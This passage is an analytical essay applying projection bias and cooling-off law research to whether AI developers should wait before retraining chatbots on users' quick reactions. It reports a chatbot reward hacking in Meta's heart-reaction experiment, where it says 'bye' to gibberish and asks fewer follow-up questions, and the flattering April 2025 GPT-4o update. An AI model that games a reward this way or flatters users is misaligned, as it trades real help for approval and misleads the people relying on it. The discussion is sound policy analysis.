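### From a passing mood to a lasting purchase

A mood that lasts an afternoon does little harm if it only affects what someone eats that afternoon. It does more harm when it settles a long commitment. Loewenstein and colleagues model this with a good that lasts D days and whose value to the buyer goes up and down from day to day. If V is its average daily value and P its price, she should buy it when D × V is at least P. With projection bias, and a value of v on the day she is in the shop, she buys when:

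D × V + α × D × (v − V) ≥ P

In an invented example, a tent costs $120, will last 100 days of use and is worth an average of $1 a day to a shopper. Its total value to her is $100, so she shouldn't buy it. But if she has just watched a film about mountaineers, the tent may feel worth $1.60 a day, or $160 in total. With α at 0.5, she values it at $130, halfway between the two totals, and buys it.

On a dull day the same bias could stop her from buying a tent she ought to have, so on a single visit she can err either way. Over many visits the errors do not balance, because she can come back for a good tent she wrongly left behind but is stuck with a bad one she bought. In the example, she buys on the first day that the tent feels worth at least $1.40. If one day in ten is like that, she has about an 88 percent chance of buying it within twenty visits. A right to return the tent would make buying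 almost as reversible as not buying.

### Coats ordered on cold days

The snack experiment was small and its stakes were trivial. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the same bias among paying customers. They matched records of about two million catalog orders for cold-weather items with the temperature on the day of each order, and checked which items customers returned.

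Returns make a good test because the ordinary account of shopping and projection bias lead to different predictions. A customer who forecasts her own tastes correctly should not be more likely to return a coat because it was cold when she ordered it. If anything, she should be less likely to return it, since cold days tend to be followed by more cold days, when she can use the coat. On a freezing day, a customer with projection bias overestimates how much she will want a warm coat in general, so she is more likely to regret the order when it arrives in milder weather.

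The customers behaved as if they had the bias. When the temperature on the order date was 30°F lower, they were 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula above to the data and estimated α at around one half, which would mean that customers predict tastes about midway between their present tastes and their actual future ones.

The effect on returns is reliable but small. If 150 of every 1,000 coats would normally be returned, a rise of 3.95 percent would add about six. Most people who order a coat on a cold day keep it, and most who return one presumably do so because of the fit or the color. The data also cannot fully separate customers who misjudge their future tastes from those who misjudge the coming winter. This ambiguity is not a serious problem for the argument about cooling-off periods, because a few days' delay would help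 with either mistake.

*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found that larger purchases also depend heavily on the weather that day, in this case the decision to buy a convertible or a four-wheel-drive. The rational explanations examined in the paper could not fully account for this. The paper suggests that projection bias might be responsible, but so might salience, meaning that sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the folding roof.

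### Sellers who create the mood

Sellers can also influence shoppers' moods. A seller who knows that customers overestimate how long their excitement will last has a reason to excite them with music, displays and enthusiastic talk, and then to make buying as quick as possible. Loewenstein and colleagues mention one-click shopping as an example. They see two benefits in cooling-off laws. Customers get a few days to reflect, and sellers gain less from hype if customers will return the goods at the seller's expense once they calm down.

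*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), an earlier version of the same paper, models both benefits. In the model, a car dealer chooses a price and an amount of hype. The hype makes owning the car more enjoyable for a while, but customers underestimate how much that enjoyment will fade, so some buy a car they would be better off without. Dealers who know about the bias use more hype, charge more, and make more of these mistaken sales than they would if customers were fully rational.

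The model then adds a waiting period. The customer cannot take the car until the next period and can cancel for a full refund before then. Part of the excitement fades during the wait. With price and hype held fixed, the range of customers who buy by mistake shrinks in proportion to the excitement that remains, so if 40 percent remains, the range is 40 percent as wide as before. The dealer also gains less from hype that fades before the final decision, and so cuts back on it and lowers the price, which shrinks the range further.

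In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, a cooling-off period does the most good when excitement fades quickly and people lose little by having the car later. They did not conclude that such periods are always worth having, since every customer who goes through with the purchase loses the use of the car during the wait. They also assumed that all customers reconsider when the wait ends, which critics of withdrawal rights dispute.

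### Ratings as a hot state

None of these authors were writing about chatbots, so applying their argument to behavior revisions is an inference. A person rating an answer may be relieved to have finished a task, pleased by a compliment, or annoyed that a familiar model has gone. The developer uses the rating to decide how the chatbot will answer many people over the coming months, most of whom will be in other states. A developer who treats the rating as a full measure of what users will value later assumes that α equals 1, though the users themselves may know that their preferences will change.

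Developers still have a good reason to use such ratings, because collecting them costs almost nothing. To find out what the same user thinks of the answer two weeks later, the developer would have to ask again, and many users would ignore the request or have forgotten the answer.

A chatbot can raise its ratings by changing how the user feels instead of by giving better help. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have done this. Users in a trial seemed to like it, and it then flattered millions of people. In a shop, the salesperson who creates the excitement and the customer who acts on it are at least on opposite sides of the sale, but when a user rates a chatbot's answer, that answer has already helped to create the user's mood.

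A developer who watches users' reactions every day also faces something like the tent buyer's problem. Suppose the developer changes the chatbot whenever complaints pass a certain level. Complaints go up and down, so they will eventually pass that level even if users are content on average, and each check is another chance to act on a temporary rise.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The clearest evidence about training on quick reactions comes from Meta, which tried it on its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart emoji, which Meta AI users can add to an answer by pressing and holding the answer. Users did this for only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages, but at a hypothetical service with a billion messages a day, that rate would still produce a million hearts a day.

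The team also considered other signals, including thumbs ratings and whether people came back the next day. It chose hearts because they were numerous enough, had a clear meaning, and were associated with continued use of the chatbot. A 10-point increase in a user's first-day heart ratio went with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may both give hearts and return, whatever the particular answers were like.

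The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. They gave it a million conversations, a tenth of which had ended in a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores closely tracked the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

Finally, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot. All three got rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

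| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score in offline tests | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent in the second version and by 28 percent in the third. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to almost 19, but the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

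People often gave a heart as they were leaving, and messages in the training data that contained the word "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The third version of the chatbot also began to say goodbye to people who had not finished. When a user typed line after line of gibberish, it kept answering with "bye". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

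Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method increased hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but this is hard to reconcile with their figures for the third version, whose helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. They are franker about the limits of hearts, reporting that the predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and tended to mark down justified refusals. They conclude that the model is likely to be useful only for improving tone, and recommend using it alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

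The experiment strongly supports one step in the case for delay, which is that favorable quick reactions can rise by more than a quarter while the chatbot's help gets worse by the company's own measure. It does not show that users changed their minds, because Meta did not go back and ask them. Some may have liked the sunnier chatbot just as much a month later.

### What a waiting rule for AI has to assume

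A rule that made developers wait before acting on reactions would help only if enough of those reactions change with time. Research on projection bias makes this plausible for reactions that depend on mood, but it is less plausible for complaints about plain errors. Even a real effect of mood may alter only a few decisions in a thousand, as in the catalog study.

The developer would also have to collect the later reactions. Consumer law gives the person who signed a contract the chance to reconsider it. A company that stored its thumbs ratings for two weeks and then trained on them would learn nothing from the wait, because the ratings would not have changed. If it instead asked users again after two weeks and trained on those replies, the second benefit that Loewenstein and colleagues found in cooling-off laws might also carry over. Training would then push the model less toward compliments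 that users no longer valued.

The later reaction also has to be the better one, and coming later doesn't make it better. In the projection bias formula, what counts is the person's state when they will use the product. The coat buyer's second opinion deserves more weight because she is now wearing the coat, in weather closer to what she bought it for. A user's second opinion of a chatbot's advice has a similar advantage if the user has acted on the advice in the meantime. Hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen how the advice turned out, is meant to capture that advantage. But a user who has merely grown used to praise over two weeks is no better a judge of it than before.

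Lastly, waiting must do little harm, and a developer's delay affects other people. A homeowner who waits three days for her windows bears the inconvenience herself. When a developer waits, everyone who uses the chatbot goes without the change, including the great majority who never rated anything. Acting too soon can also harm everyone, because a few people's clicks can change the answers that everybody gets. A waiting rule for AI therefore partly protects users from other people's hasty reactions, which is closer to the ordinary case for regulation that Camerer and colleagues start from than to paternalism. C in their condition, here the harm from waiting, would then depend on what the developer was waiting to do. Most users would lose very little by waiting two more weeks for a warmer tone, but two more weeks with a model that encourages impulsive decisions could do some of them a great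 deal of harm.

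## The case that cooling-off rights protect few people

In Loewenstein and colleagues' car-dealer model, every customer reconsiders once the excitement fades. But under most cooling-off laws, buyers must also remember that they can cancel, and then tell the seller before the deadline, and skeptics point out that hardly anyone does.

### How often buyers cancel

Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, asked sellers how often customers cancel. In 2010 his research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, nearly all home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of the 155 said no customer ever canceled within three days, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent said a tenth or more of their buyers canceled.

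Nine in ten of the businesses refused to take part, and those with the most cancellations may have been the least willing to talk. But older and foreign surveys of in-person sales also found low cancellation rates. Sovern reviews two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981, and Eidenmüller's *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011) collects figures from Germany and Britain, including some for sales made at a distance.

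| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US consumers, 1981 | People who had used the FTC rule to cancel, among more than 1,400 | None |
| US direct-selling executives, 1981 | Share of contracts canceled within three days | 0.3% |
| German doorstep sales, before the law gave a right to withdraw | Share of buyers who used a right the seller had offered voluntarily | About 1.8% |
| British doorstep sales, 2003 | Share of buyers who withdrew | About 6% |
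| German distance sales, 1998 and 2004 | Share of buyers who withdrew | 24.2%, then 35.0% |
| German distance retailers, 2010 | Share of buyers who withdrew | 12.8% for gifts, 28.5% for shoes and clothing |

Distance buyers withdraw far more often than doorstep buyers. Someone who opens a parcel and finds that the shoes don't fit has learned something new, and some people order goods just to try them. After three days, a doorstep buyer may be calmer but have no new facts. Buyers therefore seem to use the right least when only their mood has changed, which is the case most like a user's passing reaction to a chatbot.

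The highest figure for sales in person comes from Australia. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports a telephone survey of 1,500 Victorians. About four in ten had bought something with a cooling-off period in the previous two years, and 8 percent had canceled such a purchase, or roughly one buyer in five. The share of contracts canceled would be lower if people had signed several. Victoria also allowed ten days to cancel doorstep and telephone sales. By far the most common purchases were gas and electricity contracts, where a household that cancels can presumably stay with its old supplier and lose nothing.

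Buyers may rarely cancel because few regret their purchases. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had bought, and only seven people had become dissatisfied before the product arrived. McChesney, an early critic whom Sovern quotes, concluded in 1984 that the FTC rule addressed a problem that did not exist. This explanation offers little support for the law, because a right to cancel does little good if almost nobody wants to use it.

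A better measure of protection would be the share of regretful buyers who cancel. The 1981 survey found only 28 people who were less than very satisfied, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Of these, 87 percent took no action. Asked why, 63 percent said they weren't that dissatisfied. Some also thought acting would do no good (27 percent), did not want to offend the salesperson (27 percent) or found it too much trouble (19 percent).

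### Why people keep purchases they regret

Many buyers do not know that they can cancel. In Victoria, a third of those who had bought something with a cooling-off period did not know about it at the time. Written notices are a weak remedy because people sign papers without reading them. In an experiment that Sovern cites, many participants signed a consent form without skimming it. The researchers then told them that the form was fake, and that it had advised them not to sign and committed them to giving electric shocks and doing push-ups. When the researchers handed out the real form, a third of the participants signed that without reading it too.

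Buyers seem more likely to use the right to cancel when sellers tell them about it aloud. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of sellers who gave only a written notice said that buyers never canceled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One contractor said he didn't bring it up because doing so might give customers the idea of canceling.

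Buyers who know about the right may still be slow to use it. Once a buyer has signed, status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, favors keeping the purchase. So does the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one has it. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a candy bar and then offered to swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Many sellers do not deliver until the cancellation period is over, which should weaken the endowment effect. But in another experiment, merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like that restaurant more.

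People also want to believe that they chose well. Buyers can reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, by ignoring signs that they made a mistake. Gamblers at a racetrack rate a horse more highly once they have picked it to win. Hoeppner's *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) considers this wish for consistency in doorstep selling, along with surprise and the urge to return a favor. A researcher writing in Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* had studied families who signed expensive contracts at home for poor educational software, and found that they were very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed.

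Canceling can also be awkward. In Victoria, 29 percent of people thought it was too hard to cancel a contract even with a cooling-off period, and 25 percent felt uncomfortable about doing so. Some sellers add to the discomfort. An introduction agency, which finds partners for single people, told Consumer Affairs Victoria that about three clients a month tried to cancel. Its staff talked to each of them, and only one in three still canceled.

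Because of these obstacles, a withdrawal right could harm buyers. A hesitant buyer may sign because she can always cancel, and then never do so. Introduction agents in Victoria said that the right helped clients commit. But in Sovern's survey, 58 percent of sellers said that it did not make buyers more willing to sign, while 31 percent said that it did.

Sovern notes that inertia cannot fully explain why few people cancel, because some do cancel when someone tells them they can. Still, an AI developer that merely let users revise their old ratings could expect few of them to do so, even if many had changed their minds.

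### Whether the right deters bad selling

A right that few people use could still protect many. If high-pressure selling led to many cancellations, sellers might stop using it, and then few buyers would want to cancel. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern himself said that low use might mean businesses were offering better deals, or that the right was doing no good.

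The best evidence for deterrence is a case from Victoria. Salespeople at a telecommunications company closed sales by telling hesitant customers that they could change their minds during the cooling-off period. Twenty percent of the customers canceled. After the company taught its staff that this tactic was unacceptable and needlessly costly to the business, the rate fell to 5 percent. The cancellations did improve the company's behavior, but they ended a bad practice that the cooling-off period had made possible.

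State officials gave the FTC more sweeping accounts before it adopted its rule in 1972. The president of a Maryland consumer group said the group had received no complaints about home sales since the state's cooling-off law took effect. A Wisconsin official said such a law had nearly eliminated problems with freezer-meat plans. Others saw little change. In Michigan, which already had a cooling-off law, a consumer council looked at 68 complaints about doorstep sales and found that only seven buyers had asked to cancel within three business days. None of these witnesses had compared similar places with and without a law.

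The 1981 consumer survey compared satisfaction with telephone sales between states whose cooling-off laws covered those sales and states whose laws did not. In the states with coverage, 76.6 percent of buyers were very satisfied, against 69.6 percent elsewhere. However, the samples were small, and buyers in the states without coverage were slightly more likely to think they had three days to cancel. Executives surveyed that year reported little deterrence in their own firms. When asked how the rule had affected their company, 69 percent said it had no effect, and only 4 percent mentioned an end to high-pressure selling.

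Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, two economists who studied European cooling-off laws in 2000, explain why a few cancellations may not stop a seller from offering poor goods. In a passage that Sovern quotes, they divide buyers into those who will cancel if they find something better and those who will accept what they get. When the second group is larger, the seller may do best to refund the first group and keep selling the same goods.

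Dishonest sellers can also hide the right. A company in Victoria used free seminars to sell courses on getting rich, and the state's cooling-off law generally did not cover sales at such seminars. When the company promoted a cooling-off period, around 70 percent of customers asked for refunds. It then stopped promoting the right and left any money-back guarantee in the small print. This is only one company's account, but it suggests that many buyers may cancel if the selling is bad enough and they know they can.

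An unused right to cancel may even help a bad seller. First Alliance, which Sovern describes as a predatory lender, defended one of its loans in the press by pointing out that the borrower had two chances to cancel. Lawmakers can also mistake a right to cancel for enough protection, and pass a cooling-off law in place of something that would work better.

### When a withdrawal right is worth its price

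Economists who write about withdrawal rights mostly ask when the benefits justify the costs, and Eidenmüller would grant a right only if its benefits clearly exceed its costs. The benefit is that it undoes purchases worth less to the buyer than they cost to supply. The costs include handling returns, uncertainty while the period runs, and delay for people who want the goods. He also counts reduced learning as a cost, since people who have to live with a bad purchase may choose more carefully next time. That argument is weak for timeshares and large loans, because few people sign enough of them to learn much and one mistake can be ruinous.

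His conclusions depend on what went wrong with the purchase:

- **Distance sales:** The buyer is thinking clearly but cannot examine the goods. She can therefore judge whether a right to return them is worth paying for, and the law should make sellers offer her the choice.
- **Doorstep sales:** The seller's pressure distorts her judgment. The right should be mandatory, because the same pressure would distort a decision to give it up.
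- **Timeshares, credit and life insurance:** These contracts are complex, and a few days may not make them any clearer. Eidenmüller still accepts a mandatory right because the sums are large and sellers often apply pressure too.

He opposes extending the doorstep right to every sale away from the seller's premises, as EU law has since largely done. He argues that shops also pressure and surprise their customers, so the place of sale is a poor reason to treat buyers differently. He also rejects a right to withdraw from every contract, because most purchases are worth their price and buyers would have less reason to think before signing. But in a 1974 law review article that Sovern cites, Metzger and Wolkoff argued for extending cooling-off periods to retail sales in general.

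Rekaiti and Van den Bergh give similar grounds for a cooling-off right: irrational behavior, poor information, and the temporary monopoly of a seller who is alone with the customer. In their view, the right works if the buyer's judgment returns to normal before the period ends. It does little for buyers of goods they still cannot assess by then. For example, using "green" electricity for ten days does not show a customer how it was generated. Similarly, an insurance buyer finds out how good a policy is only when she makes a claim.

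#### Who pays

In a competitive market, sellers pass the cost of withdrawals on to all their customers, including those who never return anything. Eidenmüller cites research in which 10 percent of customers made 40 percent of the withdrawals. If an online shop has 100 customers who together make 20 returns a year, and each return costs the shop €10, it has to recover €200, or €2 per customer. With the same split, the ten most frequent returners cause an average of €8 of cost each and the other 90 an average of €1.33, so the 90 subsidize the ten. Some returns are abuse. German retailers report customers who "borrow" wedding dresses and evening wear for a single occasion.

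Under Eidenmüller's optional right, the shop would sell the kettle at one price with a right to withdraw and at a lower price without it. Only people who wanted the right would pay for it, and he expects competition to keep the difference small. But if only the ten frequent returners in the example above chose the right, the shop would have to charge €8 for it, which might put off a cautious shopper who rarely sends anything back.

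Ben-Shahar and Posner proposed a different rule in 2010. According to Eidenmüller, it would give buyers a right to withdraw unless the contract removed it, on the grounds that buyers are uncertain how much they will value the goods. He objects that many sellers would remove the right in their standard terms, leaving buyers no real choice.

The right seems to cost American contractors very little. In Sovern's survey, 65 percent of the sellers who answered said it had cost them nothing, and another 18 percent said very little. This is partly because so few customers cancel, and partly because a contractor who waits three days before starting work has nothing to take back. In the German figures, returns are frequent, so the right helps many buyers but costs sellers more. Skeptics therefore cannot easily argue that the same right is both useless and expensive, except where the rules are burdensome.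 Rekaiti and Van den Bergh report that some American banks stopped offering certain loans because an innocent mistake in calculating the three days could leave a loan open to cancellation for up to three years.

### What a regulator would have to know

The economists' test assumes that someone can tell a mistaken purchase from a good one. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that regulators cannot do this well enough. They borrow the argument from Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge people use in a market. They are willing to grant the findings of behavioral economics, and they include cooling-off periods among the policies those findings supposedly justify.

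A woman enthusiastically signs for a $4,000 piano on Saturday and worries about the money on Tuesday. To help her by her own standards, a regulator would first have to know which day reflects her true preference. Her being calmer on Tuesday is a reason to favor that day's preference, but calm people make mistakes too. Rizzo and Whitman cite research by Kivetz and Keinan, who found that people sometimes regret having been too farsighted and passing up a pleasure. In ten years, she may be glad that she bought the piano on impulse.

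The regulator would then have to know five more things:

- **How strong the bias is:** If enthusiasm adds only $100 to what she would pay, it may not change her decision.
- **What she already does about it:** She may have a rule of never buying anything large without asking her sister, and she may drop it if the law promises her a way out.
- **How her biases interact:** She may overestimate how much she will practice but also worry too much about spending. Correcting only the first error could leave her further from the right choice.
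- **Whether good habits will decay:** People who rely on the law to catch their mistakes may become less careful in general.
- **How people differ:** The next customer may have wanted a piano for twenty years.

Rizzo and Whitman conclude that nobody should presume such policies make people better off, and that regulators who lack this knowledge will tend to substitute their own preferences. Their conclusion is compatible with the long life of cooling-off laws. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that the laws have lasted because the justifications for them kept changing, not because they solved the problems they were meant to solve.

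Sovern found that American lawmakers chose a three-day cooling-off period more by "feel" than from evidence. At the FTC's hearings in 1971, an official asked a congressman whether three days was adequate, and he replied that he really thought it was. Other witnesses wanted five days or a week. Connecticut had tried one day, and the EU now allows fourteen. In New South Wales, an Australian welfare group asked for at least 30 days for prepaid funerals, and preferably 60, because poorer customers need that long to find free advice.

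A compulsory wait that is too long can anger the people it is meant to protect. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA) made American home buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the sale. Some waited much longer, and a crowd of buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law.

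Rizzo and Whitman's argument applies less strongly to a withdrawal right than to a compulsory wait, because the buyer makes the final decision and the regulator doesn't have to know whether this woman should own a piano. If the right also burdens other buyers very little, as asymmetric paternalism requires, a poor estimate of how many people make mistakes does limited harm. The law still favors her preference on Tuesday over her preference on Saturday, because she cannot give up in advance her right to cancel.

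### A sale that lapses unless the buyer confirms it

If people who regret a purchase tend to do nothing, the law could treat doing nothing as a cancellation. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed this in a 1970 model statute. A consumer who signed a contract away from the seller's premises would owe nothing unless she later wrote to confirm it. The group reasoned that a person pressured at home has not fully exercised her will. A witness urged the FTC to adopt the idea in 1971, but the agency chose a right to cancel instead. Australians have since debated the same change for unsolicited sales, and Consumer Action noted that the country's consumer agencies were due to report on its cooling-off laws in early 2017.

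Reversing the default, as the French rule on mortgage offers does, lets buyers who regret a purchase get out of it by doing nothing. Satisfied buyers have to act instead, but they have a reason to because they want the goods.

In a made-up example, 10 of 100 doorstep sales are mistakes that cost the buyer $200 each, and eight of those ten buyers never get around to canceling. Those eight lose a total of $1,600 under a withdrawal right, whereas under a confirmation rule all ten sales would lapse. Of the 90 satisfied buyers, nine forget to confirm and lose $20 each in reordering, and the other 81 each spend $2 worth of effort on confirming. These losses total $342, so the confirmation rule is well worth having before counting the seller's costs. If the other assumptions stay the same, it stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 2.3 percent of sales are mistakes.

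Eidenmüller, who had discussed a rule under which a contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it in 2005, decided against it. He argues that most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add a step to many good sales to stop a few bad ones. It would also encourage people to order goods, use them and let the contract lapse. Sellers could prevent that by withholding delivery until the buyer confirmed, but then all buyers would have to wait for their goods.

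Builders in Victoria spend 12 to 15 weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before a customer signs the final contract. Customers have to agree more than once, and 20 to 25 percent may drop out before signing. The builders say the five-day cooling-off period after signing is largely irrelevant. Retirement villages must allow 21 days between handing over the documents and signing, and none of the operators interviewed had ever seen a resident cancel in the three days after signing. People do back out before they commit, but the builders' customers also learn the full price during those weeks, so the dropout rate reflects new information as well as the default of no deal unless they agree again.

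Reversing the default would do less to counter the buyer's wish to stay consistent. Eidenmüller thinks it would help, but a buyer who has persuaded herself that she chose well may confirm a bad purchase as readily as she would have kept it. The seller would also have a new reason to pressure her. The introduction agency that talked two out of three clients out of canceling could just as easily phone them to ask for a confirmation. A confirmation rule would therefore probably need to bar the seller from contacting the buyer until she had decided.

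## Two alternatives to waiting: quick reversal, and notice with a choice of versions

Cooling-off periods and confirmation rules both protect people by giving a decision more time. An AI developer could try to protect users without waiting, by acting on their reactions at once and reversing mistakes just as quickly. Or it could change the model whenever it likes, but warn users first and let those who dislike the new version leave or keep the old one.

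### The case for acting at once

Developers cannot find every fault before release. OpenAI drew this lesson from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering. It wrote that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as a change in tone. If that is right, a developer learns little by holding a finished model back for two weeks, because nobody outside the company is using it.

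Waiting also prolongs whatever is wrong now. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the update was causing problems, and by Tuesday it had restored the earlier version. If a rule had made the company wait 14 days before responding to users' reactions, the flattering model would have stayed in service until May 11, encouraging impulsive actions by people who, as OpenAI had come to realize, were asking it for deeply personal advice.

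A rollback, by contrast, takes little work for the developer, which already has the earlier version and knows how it behaves. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A developer that can undo a mistake in a day can risk making more of them and learn from each. Responding quickly also makes causes easier to trace. If a developer saves up two months of complaints and then makes five changes at once, it will struggle to work out which one people dislike. OpenAI had this trouble in April 2025, when it combined several changes in one update.

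These are good reasons to correct a fault quickly, but weaker reasons to adopt a popular change quickly. Before OpenAI launched the April update, it had some evidence from real use and misread it. The company's remedies slow launches down. It promised to block a launch over problems of personality or honesty even when the A/B test looks good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before everyone else gets it. Trials with volunteers give the developer some evidence from real use while exposing few people to the faults, although volunteers may not be bothered by the same things as everyone else.

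### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

The argument for speed is strongest when a chatbot harms people who are not its users. In January 2026, Ars Technica reported that people had used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce child sexual abuse material. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, give this as an example of a company passing responsibility to its customers, because X responded by repeating that only users were responsible for what Grok produced. According to the Ars Technica headline, X had announced no fixes.

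A rule that made X wait for its users' feelings to settle would have been indefensible here. The people who asked for the images may have been satisfied with them, both at the time and two weeks later. User ratings and cancelled subscriptions would not have reflected the harm to any real child shown in the images. Each day of delay would also have let people make more images, and a later fix to Grok would not remove the copies already in circulation.

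The complaints in this case also differed in kind from complaints about a chatbot's manner. The reason for waiting is that a person's tastes may change, which doesn't apply to a report that a chatbot is producing illegal images.

### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a delay

Both sides of the argument fit into a simple comparison. Waiting pays only if the expected cost of a mistaken revision exceeds the harm done during the wait:

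m × d × L > (1 − m) × H × T

- m is the chance that the revision is a mistake.
- d is the chance that the wait would reveal the mistake before release.
- L is the total loss from releasing a mistaken revision, up to the day the developer reverses it.
- H is the harm that users and others suffer each day they go without a good revision.
- T is the length of the wait in days.

The table shows two invented cases, each with a 14-day wait. In the first, users have asked for a warmer tone. In the second, users have reported that the chatbot encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicines, and the developer has a correction ready. The dollar figures are what the people affected would pay to avoid the harm.

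| | Warmer tone | Correction of dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the revision is a mistake | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the wait would reveal it | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a mistaken revision | $3 million | $3 million |
| Daily harm of going without a good revision | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected saving from the wait | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected cost of the wait | $196,000 | $6.3 million |

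The developer should wait before making the chatbot warmer but correct the dangerous advice immediately. Delaying the correction by even one day would cost $450,000, three times what the delay could save.

The result for the warmer tone depends on how fast the developer can reverse a mistake. The $3 million loss comes from assuming that a mistaken revision does $100,000 of harm a day for 30 days. If the developer could notice the mistake and undo it within 13 days, it would do better not to wait at all. In practice, OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within five days of starting to release it, but Anthropic took 34 days to restore Claude Code's higher reasoning effort.

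The chance of finding the mistake during the wait matters just as much. It is close to zero unless the developer uses the 14 days to ask users again or test the change.

A developer cannot know most of these numbers on the day the complaints arrive, but it can usually tell whether people are complaining about a tone they dislike or a danger to someone's health. In the invented cases, that difference determines the answer.

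### What a rollback leaves behind

Quick reversal works only if somebody notices the fault, so it handles faults that annoy people much better than faults they enjoy. Users noticed the April 2025 update because its flattery was absurd, but milder flattery might have pleased most of them. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the version with the lowest helpfulness score got the most hearts, so a developer relying on users' reactions to find its mistakes would have judged that version a success.

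A rollback also restores only the model. Suppose a user quits her job on Friday after a flattering chatbot calls her business plan brilliant. A rollback by Tuesday makes the chatbot more candid, but it doesn't undo her resignation. She is in the same position as the homeowner whose old windows the firm has already thrown out.

Frequent changes are themselves disruptive, because people build routines around how a model behaves. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". If a developer tries a new change every week and withdraws half of them, everyone has to keep relearning the tool, including people who were content with it as it was.

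### Notice and exit under EU law

The other alternative lets the developer decide when to make a change but gives the user a warning and a way out. EU law already treats changes to online services this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), often called the Digital Content Directive, covers digital services that consumers pay for and many that they receive in return for personal data. A chatbot appears to fit its definition of a digital service, and free chatbots would often be covered too, since developers use many conversations for training.

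Article 19 of the directive deals with changes to a service that a company supplies over time. It does not restrict changes that the company must make to keep the service in conformity, meaning up to the standard that the contract and the law require. For anything beyond that, the company has to meet these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, such as adapting the service to new technology or a larger number of users.
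- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company explains the change clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the company also describes it reasonably in advance, in a form that she can keep, such as an email. It must state when the change will happen and what she can do about it.

When the harm is more than minor, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. If a company emails her on March 1 about a change on March 20, she has until April 19 to leave, so she can use the new version for a month before deciding. This resembles the withdrawal right for purchases, except that the period is tied to a change in the service rather than to the original contract, and leaving doesn't reverse the change.

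The right to leave does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service remains in conformity. The company can therefore either let unhappy customers leave or keep the old version running for them.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how the article might apply to a chatbot, though this is an inference. A European subscriber could have cancelled within 30 days if losing the model did her more than minor harm. Once OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, five days after removing it, the exception would probably have ended that right. The exception would not have covered free users, who had to start paying to get the model back. But a right to cancel would have added little for them, because they could already stop using ChatGPT at any time.

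Whether a change in manner counts as harm is harder to determine. The directive's recitals call for an objective test based on the quality, functions and other main features normal for services of the same kind. Under that test, a chatbot's losing the ability to read uploaded documents would probably count as harm, but its becoming less warm and more accurate might not, even if a particular user missed the old manner. Article 19 may therefore protect a user's workflow better than her attachment to a model's personality.

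The article allows quick correction because its conditions don't apply to changes needed for conformity. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that its rollback of the flattering update only returned ChatGPT to the standard customers were entitled to expect.

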